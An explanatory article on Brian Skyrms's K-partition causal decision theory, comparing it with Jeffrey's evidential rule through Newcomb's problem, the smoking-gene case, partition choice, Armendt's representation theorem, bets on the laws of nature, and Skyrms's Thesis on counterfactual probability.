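# Brian Skyrms's K-partition version of causal decision theory

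## The decision rule and the problem it answers

The K-partition version of causal decision theory is a rule for rational choice under uncertainty. The philosopher Brian Skyrms set it out in the book *Causal Necessity* (1980) and the article "Causal Decision Theory" (1982). An agent who follows it lists the possible combinations of causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence, works out how good an act would be within each combination, and averages the results, weighting each combination by how likely the agent thinks it is. Causal decision theories rank acts by what they can bring about, and Skyrms offered his version as a correction to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's older rule, which ranks acts by what they are evidence for.

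### Credence, value and Jeffrey's rule

Both rules use the same two kinds of number. A credence, P(X), is the agent's degree of belief in a proposition X, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(X | Y) is the degree of belief in X given Y, which equals P(X and Y) divided by P(Y). A value, V(X), measures how much the agent desires that X be true, which can be thought of as how welcome the news of X would be. Both rules also use a partition, which is a set of propositions, called cells, of which exactly one is true. For example, "It will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow" form a partition with two cells.

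In *The Logic of Decision* (1965) Jeffrey treated acts as propositions too, and valued an act A by the formula

V(A) = Σ_C P(C | A) × V(A and C)

where C runs over a partition of possible consequences. For each consequence the agent multiplies its credence, given the act, by the value of doing the act and getting that consequence, and then adds up the products. Jeffrey's rule is to choose an act with the highest total. As Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, points out, the formula holds for any partition whatever, provided the conditional credences exist. Consequences are merely the convenient choice.

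Usually the rule gives sensible advice. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She dislikes studying, so passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has not, while failing is worth −8 and −2 respectively. Whether or not she passes, she is better off not having studied. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. Jeffrey's formula gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying. The rule correctly recommends studying because her conditional credences reflect that studying helps her pass.

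### Newcomb's problem

P(C | A) measures how strongly A supports C as evidence, and A can be evidence for C without causally influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you will think heads more likely on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

The physicist William Newcomb built a decision problem around this gap, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, putting the million in the opaque box on a forecast of one box and leaving it empty on a forecast of two. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and that value goes by dollars. Then by Jeffrey's rule

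V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

and the agent should leave the visible $1,000 on the table. Evidentialists such as Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich accept that verdict, chiefly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports, because people who take one box fare better than people who take two.

Causal decision theorists think this verdict is a mistake, because the money is already in the opaque box or not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. A friend who knew what the opaque box held would advise taking both boxes whether it was empty or held the million, since the other box adds money either way. The agent can therefore predict the advice of someone who knows all the relevant facts, and Jeffrey's rule conflicts with that advice. Armendt, following Allan Gibbard and William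 Harper, describes the one-boxer as paying to produce evidence of a good state of affairs without doing anything to bring it about.

### Skyrms's formula

Skyrms's remedy is to split the agent's uncertainty in two. Some of it concerns things the act may affect. The rest concerns what the agent is stuck with, and this goes into a separate partition, the K-partition, each of whose cells K is a maximally specific description of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence at the time of decision. The value of an act, which Skyrms calls its K-expectation, is then

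U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C | A and K) × V(A and C and K)

The rightmost factor, V(A and C and K), is the value of doing the act and getting consequence C when the fixed background is K. P(C | A and K) is the credence that C will follow, given the act and that background. This factor depends on the act, so the rule can count the ways studying improves the student's prospects. The inner sum adds the products of these two factors over the possible consequences, which gives the value of the act if K holds. P(K) is the agent's credence in K. It is not conditional on the act because the agent cannot affect K, so the rule gives each K the same weight for every act.

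The comparison with Jeffrey's rule is exact. Because his formula works for any partition, the agent can apply it first to the cells K and then, inside each cell, to the consequences C:

V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) × Σ_C P(C | A and K) × V(A and C and K)

This is the same quantity as before, since P(K | A) × P(C | A and K) equals P(C and K | A). It differs from U(A) only in that Jeffrey weights each cell by P(K | A) and Skyrms by P(K). If P(K | A) = P(K) for every cell, the act is no evidence about the background, and V(A) equals U(A). This is true of most everyday decisions, which is why Jeffrey's rule works so well. When the act is a symptom of K, V(A) and U(A) will generally differ.

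Before Skyrms, Robert Stalnaker, and then Gibbard and Harper, had proposed using credences in counterfactuals as the weights. These counterfactuals are conditionals of the form "if A were done, C would happen". According to Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Skyrms wanted to rely on unanalysed counterfactuals as little as possible.

### The smoking gene

An example from the statistician R. A. Fisher illustrates the formula. In the 1950s, when the higher cancer rates among smokers became widely known, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer, so that smoking itself does no harm. The idea was false, but suppose an agent believes it. Armendt assigns the agent a utility of 2 for the pleasure of smoking and −1000 for cancer, and supplies the following credences for each act within each cell.

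| Consequence | Value | Smoke, gene | Smoke, no gene | Refrain, gene | Refrain, no gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and cancer | −998 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Pleasure, no cancer | 2 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Cancer, no pleasure | −1000 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Value of the act in the cell | | −843.1 | −153.1 | −844.9 | −154.9 |

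Whether the agent smokes or refrains, the credence in cancer is 0.845 with the gene and 0.155 without it, which reflects the belief that smoking is harmless. Smoking raises the credence in pleasure from 0.05 to 0.95, so it beats refraining by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in each cell. This margin stays the same after averaging with the unconditional credence in the gene, whatever that credence is, so the K-expectation rule favours smoking. For instance, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in the gene gets a K-expectation of −360.1 for smoking and −361.9 for refraining.

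Armendt's figures for this agent imply that Jeffrey's weights are about 0.85 for P(gene | smoke) and 0.15 for P(gene | refrain), which give smoking a value of about −738 and refraining about −260. Smoking is still ahead by 1.8 in both cells. But Jeffrey's rule values smoking mostly by the gene column and refraining mostly by the other, and the columns are 690 units apart. The difference of roughly 0.7 in the weights therefore lowers the value of smoking relative to refraining by about 480 units, which accounts for the whole reversal. Jeffrey's rule also has the odd result that people who believed the tobacco companies' story ought to have stopped smoking, although the companies assumed they would carry on.

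Newcomb's problem goes the same way. With "the opaque box is empty" and "the opaque box holds the million" as the cells,

U(one box) = 1,000,000 × P(million)

U(two boxes) = 1,000,000 × P(million) + 1,000

### The cells as Savage's states

The idea of unconditional weights is older than Jeffrey's rule. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) Leonard Savage had separated acts, states of the world and consequences. An act, for Savage, is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and only states have probabilities. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, presents the cells of the K-partition as "surrogates for Savage states", placed inside Jeffrey's framework of propositions. If the act and the cell together settle the payoff, the inner sum drops out and the rule shrinks to

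U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × V(A and K)

which is Savage's expected utility. Where chance or ignorance remains within a cell, the longer formula is the one to use.

One reason to keep Jeffrey's framework is that Savage's has no place for P(K | A), so the disagreement about Newcomb's problem cannot arise in it. With both conditional and unconditional credences available, Skyrms can define the expected utility of one act on the supposition of another, U(A | B) = Σ_K P(K | B) × V(A and K). Jeffrey's value is the special case U(A | A). Jeffrey's rule therefore assesses each act using the credences the agent would have on learning that it was the act performed, while the K-expectation rule assesses every act using the agent's current credences. A drawback of the K-expectation rule is that somebody has to decide which propositions count as states, and Skyrms grants that this takes causal judgment.

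### Does a self-aware agent need the rule?

Jeffrey had wanted a decision theory free of causal notions. He and Ellery Eells both came to accept that taking both boxes is right, but they held that an agent who reflects properly will choose both boxes by following Jeffrey's rule. If so, the K-partition is unnecessary. Eells argued for this at length in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), in answer to Skyrms and David Lewis.

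If the gene makes people smoke, it presumably does so by giving them a craving. Someone who feels the craving already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds no more. Eells extends this from cravings to all beliefs and desires. He argues that any common cause of a rational agent's choice and the predictor's forecast must affect the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. A self-aware agent knows what these are, and given that knowledge the choice is no further evidence about the forecast. So P(K | A) = P(K), and the two rules agree. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where the tickle is the inner sign, such as a craving.

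It needs an agent whose acts come from beliefs and desires alone, and Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, doubts that rational agents must see themselves that way. He uses a case from Bas van Fraassen in which two very similar prisoners must each confess or stay silent, and each does better by confessing whatever the other does. Each also thinks he may slip, deciding on one thing and doing the other, and that his partner tends to slip when he does. Knowing one's own beliefs and desires, however fully, does not remove that correlation, and Jeffrey's rule then favours silence. Eells and Elliott Sober reply that standards of rational choice don't properly apply to someone who expects slips of this kind. That seems right if the act is bound to be the same whatever the agent decides. In less extreme cases, as Armendt says, the agent still has a decision to make.

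Even if there are no slips, the agent still has to get from initial ignorance to full self-knowledge, a process Skyrms modelled in 1982. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains the model clearly. The agent has a credence about which act it will end up choosing, and shifts it towards whichever act currently has the higher Jeffrey value. As the agent becomes surer of its choice, the evidential link between act and forecast weakens, just as Eells and Jeffrey wanted. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher Jeffrey value as long as P(million | one box) exceeds P(million | two boxes) by more than 0.001, because the transparent box holds a thousandth of a million. An undecided agent therefore moves towards taking one box, and the link weakens until the difference falls to 0.001 and the two acts tie. Deliberation stops there, with the agent almost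 sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up certain of it.

Huttegger thinks Skyrms halts the process too early. At the tie the act is still evidence about the forecast, so the agent can still learn by reflecting. An agent who continues will see the gap close further and will turn towards taking two boxes. On this model the defence succeeds in Newcomb's problem from practically any starting point. It fails if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does, a belief Huttegger concedes is not irrational. Skyrms also makes a partial concession in his 1990 paper. He observes that an agent who knows in advance that the choice will maximise K-expectation already gives one-boxing a credence of zero. Jeffrey's value for one-boxing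 is then undefined, so it cannot conflict with the K-expectation.

But Newcomb's problem is an easy case for the defence. Taking both boxes is better in every cell, so once the act stops being evidence about which cell is actual, taking both has the higher expectation whatever the weights. In Skyrms's "Nice Demon" problem, neither act is better in every cell. A demon has predicted whether the agent will do Act 1 or Act 2, and has arranged State 1 or State 2 to match, so that the agent is rewarded if the prediction is correct. Act 1 pays 1 in State 1, Act 2 pays 2 in State 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. The agent is certain that the demon has predicted correctly, and begins with a credence of 0.9 in Act 1 together with State 1 and 0.1 in Act 2 together with State 2. Jeffrey's values are 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, which favour Act 2. The K-expectations are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.1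 × 2 = 0.2 for Act 2, which favour Act 1.

Deliberation does not bring Jeffrey's values and the K-expectations into agreement in this case. The agent's credence in a mismatch is zero, and Skyrms argues that a coherent deliberator cannot raise it. If it might rise, a bettor could get a bet that pays $1 on a mismatch from the agent for free and sell it back later at a positive price, a sure loss for the agent. So P(State 1 | Act 1) and P(State 2 | Act 2) remain at 1 as long as both acts are open, and Jeffrey's values stay at 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. If the agent settles on Act 1, her credences in Act 1 and State 1 both go to 1, and at the moment of choice the K-expectations are 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2. The rules still disagree, even though she knows what she is about to do. Skyrms draws from the case a general theorem that no coherent model of deliberation in which the conditional credences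 change continuously will make the two sets of values converge from every coherent starting point.

If the agent settles on Act 2 instead, the K-expectations of Acts 1 and 2 are 0 and 2, and both rules rank Act 2 first. Someone deliberating by Jeffrey's rule will move toward Act 2 and will not regret choosing it. The example shows that two equally self-aware agents with the same initial credences can choose different acts because they follow different rules, so Jeffrey's rule plus reflection is no substitute for Skyrms's. But Act 1 does not look especially wise, since the agent is certain to collect 2 if she does Act 2. Skyrms allows in a note that a defender of Eells and Jeffrey might deny that an ideally rational agent could have such credences in the first place.

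*Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) gives a case where intuition is plainly on the causal side. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast for conscious notice, if and only if there is some left, and that he will almost certainly not get up unless the flash makes him. His going would therefore be an excellent sign that there is popcorn, so by Jeffrey's rule he should go. Suppose he now reflects on this in the way Eells recommends. Knowing that he follows Jeffrey's rule, he grows more confident that he will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn, until he is nearly sure of both and his going gives him no further evidence. The correlation has disappeared, as Eells promised, but the man is on his way to an empty counter when all that has changed is his opinion of what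 he will do.

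## Choosing the partition: factors outside the agent's influence

The man in the cinema does better with the K-expectation rule, as long as his cells are "there is popcorn left" and "there is none left". He is nearly sure that there is none, so he keeps his seat. With badly chosen cells, Skyrms's rule can lead to choices as poor as those Jeffrey's rule leads to, and sometimes worse. Skyrms's formula gives each cell the same weight for every act, so an act's value can depend on the partition the agent uses, which it never does in Jeffrey's formula.

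Skyrms says the cells must describe, in full detail, factors that are outside the agent's influence and that bear causally on the outcome (*Causal Necessity*, p. 133, quoted by Gallow).

### What goes wrong with the wrong cells

Suppose that passing an exam is worth 10 to a student and that studying costs her 1. Her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she does not. She thinks herself equally likely to do either, so her unconditional credence in passing is 0.6. If she takes "I pass" and "I fail" as her cells, the rule gives

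U(study) = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5

U(not study) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

and she does not study. The right figures are 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8 for studying and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for not studying. The first calculation gives passing a weight of 0.6 whatever she does, and so leaves out the whole point of studying. It is the old fatalist argument with numbers added: if she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, it is wasted too.

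Avoiding correlations like the one between studying and passing is not enough, because cells can be statistically independent of the act and still be under the agent's influence. In Newcomb's problem, take "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong" as the cells. They are independent of the act, since the predictor is right 90% of the time whether the agent takes one box or two. With these cells, the rule gives 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 for one box and 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000 for two, which are Jeffrey's figures. The agent has no influence over what was predicted. But as *Decision theory and partition dependence* points out, her choice does affect whether the prediction is wrong, and nothing in the formula rules out using these cells.

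David Lewis noticed the extreme case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If all the possibilities within each cell are equally good, every act gets the same expected utility, because the cells already include the results that the acts were supposed to bring about.

The factors must also be causally relevant. An agent in Newcomb's problem might use "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow" as her partition. She has no influence over the weather, but the million may or may not be in the box in either cell, and inside a cell the rule uses credences conditional on the act. Taking one box is therefore evidence of the million, and the totals are again 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. Relevance depends on what the agent wants. Armendt suggests reading Skyrms's phrase as "relevant to the outcomes the agent cares about", so two people in the same situation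 may need different partitions.

If the cells include some of the relevant factors and leave out others, the rule goes partly wrong. Someone who thinks that two genes each cause both smoking and cancer, but whose cells mention only one of them, will still treat smoking as bad news about the other. At the limit the agent uses a single cell that covers every possibility. Its credence is 1, and the formula becomes

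U(A) = Σ_C P(C | A) × V(A and C)

which is Jeffrey's rule.

### How fine a partition has to be

Nobody could write out a maximally specific description of everything that bears on an exam, but the student doesn't need one. Suppose she thinks the exam is equally likely to be easy or hard. If she studies, her objective chance of passing is 1 on an easy exam and 0.8 on a hard one. If she does not, it is 0.5 and 0.1. Studying is then worth 9 in the easy cell and 7 in the hard cell, while not studying is worth 5 and 1. The K-expectations are therefore 8 for studying and 3 for not studying, which are the correct values. Splitting each cell by whether the exam is on white or blue paper leaves these totals the same. For example, studying for an easy exam is worth 9 on either colour, and her credences in "easy and white" and "easy and blue" add up to 0.5.

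Gallow proves this for any two partitions where one refines the other, meaning that each cell of the coarser partition is made up of cells of the finer one. He assumes that, in both partitions, each act together with each cell is possible and fixes the chances, and that the agent's credences, given the act and the cell, equal those chances. If a fine cell k lies inside a coarse cell K, then doing A in k is one way of doing A in K, so the chances are the same in both. Since the credences match the chances, the act also has the same value in both. The credences of the fine cells inside K add up to P(K), so the weighted sum does not change.

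The assumptions exclude two of the bad partitions above. In Newcomb's problem, an act and the single all-inclusive cell do not determine the chance of getting the million, which depends on what is already in the box. When the student adds "I pass" to a description of a hard exam, their credence in passing, given that cell and studying, is 1, but the chance is only 0.8.

But the partition into "correct" and "wrong" predictions satisfies both assumptions. If the prediction is correct, taking one box guarantees the million and taking two guarantees that the opaque box is empty. The partition into "full" and "empty" also satisfies both assumptions, but it gives the opposite advice. This is consistent with the theorem because neither partition refines the other. An agent can use Gallow's result to decide when to stop adding detail, but she must first settle what she can and cannot influence.

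### Agents who are unsure what causes what

The agent may not know which factors belong in the partition. The believer in the smoking gene was certain that smoking is harmless, but few real people are so sure about causes. Skyrms deals with this on pages 136–138 of *Causal Necessity*. As Armendt summarises the method, the agent builds the rival causal hypotheses into the cells, because the outcome depends on which hypothesis is true and she cannot influence that. Each hypothesis has its own list of factors that matter if it is true, and each new cell combines a hypothesis with one setting of its factors. Armendt traces the idea back to Savage.

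Take a smoker who gives some credence, h, to the hypothesis that smoking raises the chance of cancer by 0.1, and the rest to the gene story. He has three cells: "harmless, with the gene", "harmless, without the gene" and "harmful". In the first two, smoking is ahead by 1.8, as before. In the third the extra risk of cancer costs him 0.1 × 1000 = 100, which leaves smoking behind by 98.2. Overall, smoking is ahead by

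(1 − h) × 1.8 − h × 98.2 = 1.8 − 100h

so he should give it up if his credence in the harmful hypothesis is above 0.018. Armendt's own list of hypotheses includes one on which aliens run cancer experiments from afar on people they select from among smokers. That would get a cell too.

### Eells's objection and Armendt's theorem

Ellery Eells objected that Skyrms's theory demands too much of the agent. As Armendt reports the objection, an agent who wants to use the theory needs a general way of finding the right partition. She must therefore understand what puts a state outside her influence and what makes a state causally relevant to an act's having a certain outcome. Eells thought that a useful decision theory, even one about how people ought to choose, could not reasonably require such a subtle understanding. He also complained that Skyrms had no representation theorem, which would show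 that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there are credences and utilities for which those preferences match expected utility. Jeffrey's theory had such a theorem, which guaranteed that the theory applied widely.

Armendt supplied the theorem in 1986, using a result of the economist Peter Fishburn. His starting point is preference under a hypothesis. A person may strongly want to have medical insurance, supposing that she is in hospital, without much wanting to be in hospital, supposing that she has insurance, although the two cases describe the same combination of facts. The theory also uses preferences among lotteries whose prizes are the truth of propositions. Armendt lays down eleven axioms. One of them implies, for example, that if swimming on a sunny holiday is at least as good as swimming on a cloudy one, then swimming on a holiday that may be either comes somewhere between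 the two. Preferences that satisfy all eleven determine a unique set of credences, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. It also follows that

U(A) = Σ_B P(B) × U(A, B)

where U(A, B) is the utility of A under the hypothesis B.

This holds for any partition, even "pass" and "fail". The reason is that U(study, fail) is not the value of studying and failing. Supposing that she fails, the student has a credence of 0.35 ÷ 0.4 = 0.875 that she did not study, and studying still looks like a good idea. To get from this formula to Skyrms's, the agent must be able to replace the utility of A under the hypothesis K with the utility of A under the hypothesis "K, and I do A". Armendt therefore proposes a test: a cell is adequate if adding "I do A" to it leaves the preference for A unchanged. (The descriptions of the consequences must also be full enough to carry all of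 the act's value.)

The test gives the right results for the cells discussed so far. The cell "the opaque box is empty" passes, because if the agent supposes it, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 whether or not she also supposes that she takes both. Without a cell, supposing that she takes both lowers her preference for doing so, since it is a sign that the box is empty. The cell "I fail" does not pass, because once the student also supposes that she studied, studying becomes wasted effort. "The prediction is correct" does not pass either. If the agent supposes only that, she may be a one-boxer with a full box in front of her, and taking both could bring in $1,001,000. If she also supposes that she takes both, the box must be empty, so taking both is worth $1,000.

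Armendt's theorem answers the second complaint, but in 1988 Armendt conceded that Jeffrey's foundation, which draws on work by Ethan Bolker, still had advantages over his own. Jeffrey's puts acts, states and consequences in a single set of propositions and does not need the extra lotteries. Armendt could not yet build a causal theory on a similar foundation, but he found why Jeffrey's own theorem doesn't work for one. An agent who prefers two boxes in Newcomb's problem violates Impartiality, an axiom Jeffrey needs to infer equal credences from preferences. James Joyce later proved a more general theorem that covers both causal and evidential decision theory.

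The complaint about causal knowledge is harder to answer. It is partly mistaken, since the agent does not have to know the true causal structure. As Armendt says, a K-partition is right for a decision if it fits the agent's own beliefs and preferences. She doesn't need a philosophical account of causation either, only preferences that pass Armendt's test. But Eells is right that the rule depends on causal judgements, and the test does not remove them, because the agent uses them in forming her preferences. To say how good it would be to take both boxes, supposing that she takes one and that the prediction is correct, she has to keep the contents of the box fixed while varying her act. That is a causal judgement, even if she expresses it as a preference.

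These causal judgements may not be too subtle to ask for, since most people can tell that a full box stays full whichever hand they put out. Jeffrey's rule also requires causal judgement. Skyrms observes that picking out the acts takes some, since an act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. More seriously, the test only checks a partition somebody has already thought of and gives no procedure for finding one. Armendt also notes that passing the test isn't necessary, because a partition may fail it and still give the right answer by coincidence.

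### Bets on the past and the laws

If anything is outside our influence, the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe are, so a maximally specific cell should include both. But if the laws are deterministic, together they determine everything that happens, including what the agent will do. Brian Hedden used this in 2023 to construct a pair of bets, which Gallow examines. Let Q be the proposition that the laws of nature, given how the universe began, guarantee that you will take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic, and you must take one of the bets.

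| | Q | not Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1 | −10 |
| Bet B | 10 | −1 |

If the cells are Q and not-Q, bet B's payoff is 9 higher than bet A's in each cell, so the K-expectation rule recommends B. Yet you are almost certain that you will win 1 if you take A and lose 1 if you take B.

Gallow replies that Q cannot be a cell. It is impossible to take B when the laws and the initial state entail that you take A, so nobody could get the 10 in the table by taking B, and "B and Q" has no value to put into the formula. He argues that Skyrms is committed to excluding such cells, though Skyrms never says so. If a cell is outside your influence, it would still be true whichever available act you did, so it must be compatible with every one of those acts.

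The laws are surely outside your influence, and so is the initial state, but it doesn't follow that you have no influence over the two taken together. Gallow gives an example from quantum physics. A filter lets through 90% of horizontally polarised photons and 10% of vertically polarised ones. You can send it a pair of photons that will turn out to have either the same polarisation or opposite ones, with either orientation equally likely for each photon. Each photon has a 50% chance of getting through whichever pair you send. But your choice affects the chance that both get through, which is 41% for the matching pair and 9% for the opposite pair.

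If Q is not available, the obvious cells are "the laws are deterministic" and "they are not". Given the first, A wins 1 and B loses 1, so A's K-expectation is close to 1 and B's is −1. This assumes that you have no influence over whether the laws are deterministic, which some philosophers would dispute. On one common view, if you had chosen otherwise, the distant past would have been the same and a small "miracle" would have broken the actual laws. On that view, if you in fact take B, taking A would have made Q false and lost you 10. Gallow works out the consequences for Lewis's version of the theory, whose cells specify what each bet would pay. A's expected utility is 11 × P(A) − 10 and B's is −1, so A is better only if your credence that you will take it is above 9/11. Others hold that the past would have been slightly different, in which case you control A's payoff and should take A. In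 *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow argues that neither the laws nor the past would have been different.

Arif Ahmed's version of the bets, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, is harder to deal with. His proposition is that the laws of the actual world in particular, together with the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, determine that the agent makes the bet corresponding to A. A universe in that state could have had other laws, and the agent could have taken B in it. So both cells are compatible with both acts, and which cell is true depends only on the state of the world on that date. If the past would have been the same whatever she did, B is better by 9 in each cell, as Gallow agrees. She is certain that she will not collect the 10, so its value has to come from the terms of the bet. Ahmed thinks it absurd to recommend a bet that the agent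 is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win, and concludes that causal decision theory is false.

A two-boxer need not be persuaded by this. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* compares the state of the world long ago to the prediction in Newcomb's problem. A favourable state would be good news, but the agent cannot affect it now. The intuition in favour of A may also come from imagining a slightly different case, in which the bookmaker settles the bet by watching what the agent does. In that case she controls the payoff, and causal decision theory also recommends A. Boris Kment agrees with Ahmed about the examples but keeps a broadly causal approach. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination* he proposes that an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision does not affect.

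Ahmed has a companion case about the laws of nature, which Adam Elga adapts in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. The agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory S. She can raise her hand to affirm S or lower it to deny S, and she wants only to speak truly. Surely she should affirm S. But according to *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Ahmed notes that Skyrms's 1984 version of the rule gives no verdict. If a cell includes both S and a full description of the past, only one of the two acts is possible in it, so the other has no defined value there.

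She can get a verdict by leaving something out of the cells, but the verdict depends on what she leaves out. Suppose speaking truly is worth 1 and her credence in S is 0.9. If the cells are "S" and "not S", raising her hand has a K-expectation of 0.9 and lowering it 0.1. If the cells describe only the past, lowering it does better in every cell. Where S predicts from the past that she lowers her hand, raising it would refute S, so she would certainly be affirming a falsehood, while lowering it leaves some chance that S is false. Where S predicts that she raises her hand, lowering it would refute S and make her denial true.

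Skyrms's conditions give a reason to prefer the first partition. The agent's act and whether S is true together determine whether she speaks truly, so the cells don't need to describe the past. If they describe only the past, they don't specify whether S is true, and her act counts as evidence about the laws, much as taking one box counted as evidence about the million when the cells described the weather. So perhaps "maximally specific" should mean "specific enough to determine what matters, and compatible with every act". On this reading, the agent affirms S. She also takes bet B in Ahmed's other case, where her act and the past determine the payoff, so the cells don't need to include the laws.

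## Chance and "would" conditionals in Skyrms's theory

Skyrms avoided the unanalysed counterfactuals of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper because he thought "would" conditionals ambiguous. Gallow illustrates the ambiguity with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is never wrong. You have taken both boxes and won $1,000. One friend says that if you had taken only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have won the million. Another says that if you had taken only the opaque box, it would still have been empty and you would have won nothing. Many people can hear both remarks as true. An agent who used the first reading would take one box. Causal decision theory requires the second, which holds fixed everything except the act and what it influences. Skyrms's cells hold these things fixed by definition, and he used the cells, together with chance, to explain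 the conditionals.

### Credence and chance within a cell

Chance is objective probability, which depends on the state of the world and not on anyone's opinion. Skyrms assumed that a cell K and an act A together determine a chance for each consequence C, written Ch(C | A and K).

Suppose a coin is biased two to one, and the agent thinks it equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails. She cannot influence the bias, so her cells are "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails". If she tosses the coin, the chance of heads is 2/3 in the first cell and 1/3 in the second. Her credence in heads, given the toss and the cell, should equal that chance. Averaged over the cells, her credence in heads is 1/2, which is the right credence even though she is certain that the chance is not 1/2.

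Lewis called the rule that credences should match known chances the Principal Principle. It has an exception for people with "inadmissible" evidence, which is evidence about how a chance process turns out that goes beyond information about the chances. Someone who has seen next week's winning lottery numbers should not set her credences by the odds. For everyone else, chances can replace the conditional credences in Skyrms's formula:

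U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C Ch(C | A and K) × V(A and C and K)

Conditional credence matches chance only within a cell. If the agent tosses her coin twice, her credence in heads on the second toss, given heads on the first, is 5/9, which is not the chance of heads under either bias. Given a cell that specifies the bias, her credence in heads on the second toss is 2/3 or 1/3, however the first toss lands.

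### Skyrms's Thesis

Skyrms's analysis of "would" conditionals uses the same materials. According to what philosophers now call Skyrms's Thesis,

P(if A were done, C would happen) = Σ_K P(K) × Ch(C | A and K)

so the agent's credence in the conditional equals her expectation of the chance of C given A. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, gives a plain example. You decide not to enter a lottery with 100 tickets. How confident should you be that you would have won if you had bought one? Just before your decision, the chance of winning, given that you entered, was 1/100, and that seems to be the answer. If you are unsure of the chance, you take an average. For an untossed coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to have been 30% or 60%, your credence that it would have landed heads should be 45%.

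Skyrms also held that "If A were done, the chance of C would be x" is true when A and the factors outside the agent's influence determine a chance of x for C. Gallow notes that, given these analyses, Skyrms was willing to accept both Gibbard and Harper's decision rule and Lewis's generalisation of it.

Skyrms presents the idea in *Causal Necessity* and in a 1981 paper, "The Prior Propensity Account of Subjunctive Conditionals". A propensity is a chance understood as a physical tendency, such as a coin's tendency to land heads. It is "prior" because a conditional about the past depends on the chances at that earlier time. A pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams shows why the time matters. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is almost certain, because we know somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful. If Oswald was acting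 alone, then just before the shooting there was only a small chance that someone else would shoot Kennedy, given that Oswald did not.

Skyrms called the number in his formula a "Basic Assertability Value" rather than the probability that a conditional is true. Bradley (2021) explains in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals* that results by Lewis and others had persuaded Skyrms that conditionals like the one about the lottery have no truth values. Later writers mostly treat the number as a credence.

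The main alternative was Stalnaker's account, which uses a selection function. For each possible world, the function picks out a world where A is true, and the conditional is true if C holds there. Skyrms (2013), in *The core theory of subjunctive conditionals*, argues that, for conditionals involving chance, the two approaches are different ways of calculating the same quantity. Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, describes a version of the selection function that divides each world's probability among several worlds instead of picking a single one. In the biased coin example, a world where the coin favours heads and nobody tosses it gives two thirds of its probability to worlds where the coin lands heads and one third to worlds where it lands tails. Doing the same for the other bias and adding the results gives heads a probability of 1/2, as before.

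### A symptom that does not cause the disease

Skyrms's Thesis differs from ordinary conditional credence when A is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose one person in ten has a certain disease. Of those who have it, 90% get a rash, and so do 10% of those who don't. The rash has no effect on whether anyone has the disease. Then

P(disease | rash) = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5

In Skyrms's theory, the probability that you would have the disease if you had a rash is the expected chance of disease given a rash. The cells are "disease" and "no disease". The chance is 1 in the first cell and 0 in the second, so the expected chance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Getting a rash would be evidence that you have the disease, but it would not cause the disease.

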